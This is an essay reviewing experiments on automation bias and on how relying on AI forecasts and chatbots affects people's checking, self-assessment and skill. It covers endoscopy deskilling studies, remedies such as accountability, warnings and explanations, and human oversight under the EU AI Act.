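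In the box experiment, by contrast, believing that the AI was accurate gave people a reason to act as they hoped it had predicted. The difference may be that the prediction determined how much money was in Box B but had no effect on what people received for choosing a card. To defy a prediction, people also need some idea of what it is. Participants in Gorny's experiment knew the range and could profit by giving less, while those in the box experiment had to guess and could lose money if they guessed wrong.

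This explanation rests on comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers would have to run a single experiment that varies both what people know about a prediction and what they lose by defying it. Still, the explanation fits the employment example, where defiance is hardest. A job-seeker in group B can resent her forecast and search harder, but she gets less help because the service has already acted on the forecast.

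## What reliance does to critical judgement

Someone who defies a forecast has formed her own opinion of it. Premise 6 of Nowotny's argument is that people who rely on predictive systems lose the capacity to form such opinions because their critical judgement weakens. This could mean that people check less while a system is available, misjudge how well they are doing with it, or become worse at judging without it. Researchers can test the first two claims by watching people use AI. To test the third, they have to take the AI away and see whether people do worse than if they had never used it.

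### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, which people can reject if they stop to check it. For example, if a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, the pen costs 10 cents. Many people first think it costs 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the total would be $2.40.

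In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven such puzzles in three preregistered experiments. In the first, 238 people could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each puzzle, and 121 others had no AI. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

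Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over one part of a task, such as the arithmetic, and stays in charge of the rest.

The 80% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people often give anyway. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, and people with access to a wrong answer solved 31.5%. Suppose that those who left the chatbot closed still solved 45.8%. Then those who consulted it, on 52.8% of the puzzles, must have solved about 19%:

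0.472 × 45.8 + 0.528 × 18.7 ≈ 31.5

If the people given wrong advice would also have solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot, the advice led them to miss a puzzle they would have solved about 27 times in 100. In the other 50 or so cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Some may have thought of the tempting answer first and asked the chatbot to confirm it. Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers but not how carefully people considered them, so they could not tell these people from those who never thought about the puzzle.

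The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But participants with the time limit did not consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without the limit) or follow its wrong answers more often (72%, compared with 75%). Jung and Seiter, by contrast, found that time pressure made people more willing to use an algorithm's forecast. One reason for the difference may be that a forecast on the screen takes a second to read, while asking a chatbot a question uses up much of the 30 seconds.

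In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the comparison group rejected 20%.

| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
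| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped people about as much without AI as with it, so access to wrong AI answers still lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 in the group without payment or feedback. The paid group rejected more bad advice, but they also had more correct answers of their own to lose. The experiment cannot show whether they tried harder for the money or learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable, because the same people received both.

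People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. Those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to be misled. Their advantage may have come more from skill at puzzles than from scepticism, since someone who can solve a puzzle can also see that the chatbot has got it wrong. But in the second experiment, the 170 people who used the chatbot at most once trusted AI less and enjoyed thinking more than the others, though they scored no higher on the intelligence test. Participants filled in the questionnaires on trust and thinking after the puzzles, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

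The experiments support the claim that people check less while a chatbot is available, but they give no sign that people's reasoning got worse. In the second and third experiments, people who were neither hurried nor paid solved the one puzzle they had to do without AI 46.9% and 42.4% of the time, close to the 45.8% for people in the first experiment who never had AI. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and some people got that puzzle before they had used the chatbot much. The trial of physicians who received faulty advice from ChatGPT also doesn't show whether their reasoning got worse, because the researchers did not test them again without ChatGPT.

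### Judging one's own performance

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people who use AI know how well they are doing. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right but had actually got 13.0, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI.

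Aalto University announced the research under a causal headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second study is a better test of that claim because it had its own comparison group without AI. The researchers also promised its 452 participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| Average out of 20 | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
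| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People without AI overestimated their scores just as much. ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.6 questions and the average estimate by 3.5, so as a group people judged the benefit almost exactly. People with and without ChatGPT were also about equally able to tell which of their answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without, compared with 50% for guessing.

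Participants in the first study also estimated how many questions they would have solved alone. Their average estimate was 11.6 both before and after using ChatGPT. That was probably too high, but working with AI had not led them to mistake its ability for their own. They misjudged ChatGPT more than themselves. After the task, they estimated that it would have answered 17.7 questions correctly on its own, but it averaged 13.65 in the researchers' tests. This fits Nowotny's claim that people credit such systems with more knowledge than the systems have.

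Without AI, people with low scores tended to overestimate themselves much more than people with high scores, as the Dunning–Kruger effect predicts, but the difference was smaller when people used ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on these results, argues that people normally judge their own competence by the quality of their work, and that AI makes this unreliable because a novice can produce work that looks like an expert's. In both studies, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

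By contrast, when 704 people in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) predicted their scores on a final test, they guessed too low on average. Those who had practised without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and those who had practised with ordinary AI by 0.53, but the study found no significant difference between its five groups. People may be worse at predicting their own behaviour than their scores. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of tasks on average, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

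People misjudge their performance with or without AI. Overestimating it also does not mean their ability has declined, just as a driver can overestimate her skill for years without becoming a worse driver.

### Repeating an AI's mistakes after it is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, come closer to testing for lost ability, because they took the AI away. Participants looked at made-up tissue samples and decided whether each came from a patient with an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the rest, more light cells did. Some participants also saw a verdict from a simulated AI, which was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and right about all the others.

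In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI and then 25 more without it. People using the AI misclassified 35% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 6% among people working alone. After the AI was removed, its former users still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% among those who had worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate hardly fell after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%.

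People made almost no mistakes on the other clear-cut samples, either while using the AI or afterwards, so they had not grown careless or forgotten how to compare two colours. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to return to careful inspection after relying on someone else's verdict, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation fits better, since general inattention should also have caused mistakes on other samples. When samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, former AI users also leaned towards the category the AI had wrongly given to the 40% samples.

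A pupil can learn a false rule from a bad teacher in the same way, and we would not conclude that she had lost the ability to learn or judge. If the AI had been right about the difficult samples, the same process might have made people better at the task. Still, people who have learned the AI's rule will tend to agree with it, which makes its mistakes harder to catch. In the third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made errors, but many relied on it anyway.

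Practising without the AI first did not protect people. Half of the participants in the third experiment started alone and misclassified 7% of the critical samples, but they misclassified 37% once they had the AI. Scores varied widely around these averages, which suggests that some people copied the AI most of the time while others hardly ever did.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves, in a range of tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a report by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. But Vicente and Matute tested people immediately after they had used the AI, on a task they had learned the same day, so their results cannot show whether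 the copied errors last for a week or would replace a rule someone had used for years.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had begun using such software. Working without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

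This is the most direct evidence that skilled people lose ability by using AI. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, so the six-point fall is probably not chance. But it compared two periods without a control group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the fall. Sánchez therefore classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

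In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more.

| Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
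|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they were using it. Neither group's performance afterwards differed significantly from before, and about as many individual endoscopists improved as got worse.

These results contradict the Polish ones less directly than they seem to. Budzyń and colleagues measured work without AI while the endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after endoscopists had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because people who switch between working with and without AI may search less actively on the days without it and recover once it is no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists'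 eyes travelled less over the screen when AI was on.

The experienced endoscopists in Norway may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their results even while they were using it. Their confidence interval is also compatible with a real decline from 28% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the one in Poland.

The inexperienced group relied on the AI enough to benefit, but they were still learning the job, and their examinations in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first. Their rise from 32% to 36% after using AI would be a small gain if ordinary practice would have made no difference, but a loss if it would have taken them to 40%. Nobody can tell which it was without a group that never used AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

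A change in the mix of patients can also hide a change in skill or be mistaken for one. In the Norwegian data from before and during AI use, endoscopists found polyps in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients had been in the second group instead of the first, the overall rate would have been about six percentage points lower with no change in skill. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded.

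Two other studies suggest that reliance on AI does not generally erode skill. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that detection without AI held steady over three years after a hospital introduced AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on their own than those with conventional training. That study compared only six endoscopists, using existing records, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

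### When handing over a task makes sense

Handing over a task may be sensible even if people become worse at it. Few people regret that they can no longer work out a square root by hand. In the studies above, people often did better by relying on AI. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it in the first experiment still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it. Fernandes and colleagues' participants would have done slightly better if they had copied ChatGPT's answers, since it averaged 13.65 on its own. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

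A stronger example is a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. A radiologist who read without AI to stay in practice would be putting her own skill ahead of her patients' health.

The benefit depends on how often people have to manage without the system. Suppose an endoscopist finds growths in 28% of patients before she starts using AI, then in 34% when it is on and 22% when it is off. If she has it for a share *s* of her patients, her overall rate is

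34*s* + 22(1 − *s*),

which is higher than 28% only if *s* is more than one half. With AI for 90% of her patients, she would find growths in 32.8%. With AI for 30%, she would find them in 25.6% and would have done better never to start. The calculation assumes that the AI stays as good as it was, and an endoscopist whose own eye has got worse is less likely to notice if it doesn't.

People also hand tasks to AI when they gain nothing by it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort on tasks that included adding 27 and 56 and naming the colour made by mixing white and black. The paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, who on their own were right more often than the chatbot, did no better with it (63.3%) than without it (64.2%).

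This reply answers the complaint that relying on AI is foolish, but Nowotny's premise is about judgement, which people can lose even when relying on AI is sensible. The loss matters most where people need judgement to decide when to rely on the system. In the earlier example of calibrated reliance, a person gained the last three correct answers by recognizing the unusual forecasts and deciding those cases herself. She could not have done that if she had lost the ability to recognize them.

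### Measuring a lasting loss

To show that AI erodes judgement, researchers would have to measure people's unaided performance, assign some of them at random to use AI for months while others did the same work without it, and then test everyone without AI. The loss would be the difference between the two groups' changes:

loss = change without AI − change with AI

Suppose both groups of trainees start by finding growths in 30% of patients. After a year, those who worked alone find them in 38%, and those who used AI find them in 34% when working without it. The AI users have improved, but by four points less than they would have without AI. A study with no control group would show only the improvement, so it would report that AI had done no harm.

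Reliance on AI may more often keep people from learning a skill than make them lose one they already have. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bastani and colleagues in which students improved their maths results by 48% with ChatGPT but did 17% worse than a control group in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also reports that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, and argues that calculators did not have this effect because they left the reasoning to the student. Neither result shows that people forget skills they already have, so researchers would need to study beginners and experts separately.

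The unaided tests would have to continue for some time, because people who do badly on the first day without AI but recover within a week were only out of practice. The loss is lasting if people still do worse after six months of working alone. The tests should include the kinds of case the AI got wrong as well as cases it got right, to show whether people have copied its errors.

Such a study would also have to test judgement itself, because finding polyps is a visual skill and someone could get worse at it while still being able to question a forecast. Researchers could give people sound and flawed forecasts with the evidence behind them, then record which evidence they look at, which forecasts they reject and how confident they are. If former AI users looked at less evidence and accepted more of the flawed forecasts than people who had never used AI, and still did so months later, that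 would be the loss Nowotny describes.

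## What helps people check a prediction

People with sound judgement don't always apply it to a forecast. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, and people in the 1993 flight simulation watched an automated routine more closely when its reliability varied. These conditions are hard to arrange in ordinary work. A doctor can't get immediate feedback on a ten-year forecast, and nobody wants to make a system less reliable just to keep its users alert. Researchers have tested several other remedies, but most work on only some errors.

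### Making people answerable for accuracy

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for evidence before making it. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a simulated cockpit with an imperfect automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. What people are accountable for matters, because a clerk who must explain only why her cases take so long has a reason to accept the computer's prediction sooner.

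The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with similar opportunities for error, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Regardless of their group, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps the experimenters could add little to the responsibility that pilots already feel at work. But careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, so the correlation does not show that feeling accountable made them careful.

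Results on accountability and responsibility are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

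Accountability can also make people more likely to follow the system. Someone who wrongly overrules it may take all the blame, while someone who wrongly follows it can put some of the blame on the software. If a hospital asks its doctors to explain only decisions that depart from the software's advice, it holds them accountable for disagreeing with the software rather than for making the right decision.

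### Letting people experience failures

People who have seen a system fail may watch it more closely than people who have only heard that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults.

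In the main session the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The groups were tiny, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The students who had experienced failures in training had also been checking the system more often when nothing seemed wrong, making about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

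When the aid missed another fault later in the session, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). The untrained students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, which is reassuring only where the first failure does little harm.

The training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it; the groups did not differ. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed, so training would have to include each kind of failure.

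Checking was not always enough to prevent errors. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. Skitka had concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not look, but these students either did not understand what they saw or believed the aid anyway.

### Asking for a judgement first

A person who reads a forecast before forming her own opinion may never form one. If she has to write down her answer first, she can at least see when the forecast differs from it.

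In 2024 Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge the guilt of fictitious defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before judging the case themselves than when they saw it afterwards. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had tested a similar design in 2021, along with two others that also made it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which may discourage companies from using them.

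Answering before seeing the algorithm's prediction reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The participants in Holbrook's drone experiments always answered before the robot did, but still changed their answer more than half the time when it disagreed. The 26 medical students whose diagnoses got worse had also ranked the possibilities themselves before they consulted the chatbot.

This method also requires a person who can make a reasonable judgement alone. A cardiologist can estimate a patient's risk before she opens the software. The man with the DNA test could only guess, so he would learn almost nothing from seeing that the test disagreed with him.

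### Warning people about errors

Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes little effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings with the tissue-sample task from their earlier work, in which people use a simulated AI and then continue without it. The AI was again wrong about one kind of sample, so about 17% of its recommendations were incorrect.

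In the first experiment, 175 students were split into three groups: one read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one read that 80% were correct, and one read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people read a description of medical AI, and half of them also read that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help.

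| Share of errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
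| Third experiment: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that a one-sentence warning can prevent a good share of these errors. Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the warning made hardly any difference while people were using the AI, and those who had read it still made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

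Vicente and Matute argue that the warning nevertheless protected people once the AI was gone, because the unwarned group then differed reliably from the group that had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. This comparison is indirect, and when the warned and unwarned groups are compared directly, the difference between 15% and 24% is not significant.

In the first experiment, the students who received no information later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate than the other two groups' estimates of 27% and 35%. Yet they followed the AI's mistakes most often. If the warnings worked, they probably did so by making people more careful rather than better informed.

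### Rejecting good advice

In the first of these experiments, the warning did not make people reject correct recommendations. But the task was easy, because people could usually see which colour was more common in a sample. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad may respond to a warning by rejecting more of both. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

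Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 90 right. Its user rejects 2 of the right forecasts and follows 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 10 mistakes. After a warning, she follows only 4 of the wrong forecasts, which halves her commission errors, but she also rejects 8 of the right ones and now makes 12 mistakes. With a more accurate system, she would have to be more selective about which forecasts she doubts, because fewer of them would be wrong.

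BrainFacts reports that when 40 clinicians checked knee scans for torn ligaments, AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes, so eliminating it would have prevented fewer than two mistakes per 100 scans. If the clinicians had ignored the AI to avoid this bias, they would have made about nine more mistakes per 100 scans.

### Explaining the advice

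An explanation could help people decide which predictions to doubt. If it shows that a flood model's low forecast depends on a dry weekend, someone who has just walked home through heavy rain knows that something is wrong. But people may also take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. This may be why more people followed Nayyar's robot when it said it knew the closest exit.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects. They asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

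On average, the AI led participants to abandon 1.0 correct answers and correct 0.6 wrong ones, so consulting it left them slightly worse off. Those who found the AI more transparent abandoned more correct answers and corrected more wrong ones. They also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held those opinions abandoned more correct answers. Among people who considered the AI similarly competent and responsible, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer correct answers.

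Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people resist bad advice but can also make them more likely to follow it. Their experiment does not establish the second effect. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they only measured people's opinions of the AI, and did so after the task. Someone who had just switched to the AI's answer may have called it competent to justify the switch. The explanations themselves had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful changes, and a correlation at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven in a sample of this size.

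People also may not respond to explanations the way they say they do. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, describes participants who said they relied more on an AI when its recommendations came with better explanations, but who did not rely on it more.

In a 2025 review of 35 studies of automation bias, Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti similarly found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions. Complicated or misleading explanations may even strengthen misplaced trust. They recommend explanations that lead people to verify the advice. The hiring experiment fits this suggestion, because people did better when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. A recruiter can compare separate ratings with the application.

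### Putting a person in charge

Governments often respond to the risk of bad algorithmic decisions by requiring a person to oversee the system. This gives the overseer formal control, but whether she has real control depends partly on whether she can tell when the system is about to fail.

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students in Zurich play 30 rounds of a video game in which the player lands a spaceship. The students then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings by an AI and by a human, and predicted whether each landing would succeed. The AI and the human succeeded equally often, but the AI flew in an unfamiliar way, touching down outside the landing area and sliding into it.

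The students correctly predicted about 67% of the human's landings and 58% of the AI's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, answering "success" every time would have been slightly more accurate for the AI than the students' predictions were. The students had no feedback, so they could not have known this. An overseer most needs to foresee failures, but students who knew they were watching the AI recognized only 54% of its failures.

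The students' average guess of how many of the AI's landings they had predicted correctly was close to the actual number, so they were not overconfident on the whole. But they did not notice that the AI was harder to predict than the human. Students who were better at landing the ship themselves thought they were also better at predicting, but they were not. If this holds elsewhere, an employer who appoints the most skilled worker as overseer may get someone who is more confident but no better at predicting what the system will do. Kandul and colleagues tested novices on one game, though, and an overseer with years of experience might learn how a system tends to behave.

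In 2022, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by suggesting otherwise. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when the system causes harm, that person is blamed instead of those who built or bought it. Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that using it is appropriate and that their form of oversight works.

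### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

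The original text applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Whether a company must already comply depends on whether, and in what form, that proposal became law.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. The students in Skitka's crew study who learned about omission and commission errors still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the problem to the user, the system's design and the organization that uses it. Article 26 of the Act partly reflects this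 view by requiring organizations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have for each decision, or what she should be able to check the system against.

### A flood forecaster who can refuse

The best reply to Green is that oversight often fails because overseers lack time, independent information or the authority to refuse, and that organizations can supply all three. Suppose a forecaster must decide by 8 p.m. whether to evacuate a riverside town, because the evacuation takes six hours and any flood would arrive at 2 a.m. At 5 p.m. a computer model estimates a 3% chance of a flood. Evacuating would cost $1 million and prevent $20 million of harm if the flood came, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. Based on the model alone, she should not evacuate.

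She has three hours, enough to make some calls. If she were responsible for 60 rivers, she would have three minutes for each and could do little more than approve the model's forecasts.

A volunteer upstream reads her a very high level from an old gauge that the model does not use. Readings this high came before 60% of past floods, but also on 10% of similar nights without a flood. The reading therefore multiplies the odds of a flood by six, from 3:97 to 18:97, or a chance of about 16%. She should evacuate the town. If the model had already used this gauge, she would be counting the same evidence twice. If the model's own gauge had jammed, checking that gauge again would only have repeated the mistake, as copying positions from the GPS did on the Royal Majesty.

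To check a prediction, a person needs a second source of information and a rough idea of how good that source is. She does not need to understand the model or foresee how it will behave, which Kandul's students found very hard.

She also needs the power to act on her conclusion. If only a regional office can order an evacuation, and its rule is to follow the model, her phone calls make no difference. Even if the decision is hers, she will learn to follow the model if her employer punishes her for the first unnecessary evacuation. At a 16% chance, about five in six evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, so her superiors should judge her by whether her decision was reasonable given the evidence she had at 8 p.m.

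A flood forecaster can write down her own estimate before she opens the model's forecast, and her training can include both floods that the model missed and floods that it wrongly predicted. Her agency can test whether its oversight works, as Green demands, by mixing wrong forecasts into its drills and counting how many the forecasters catch. It should also count how many correct forecasts they reject. The agency should then plan for the wrong forecasts that its forecasters are likely to miss.
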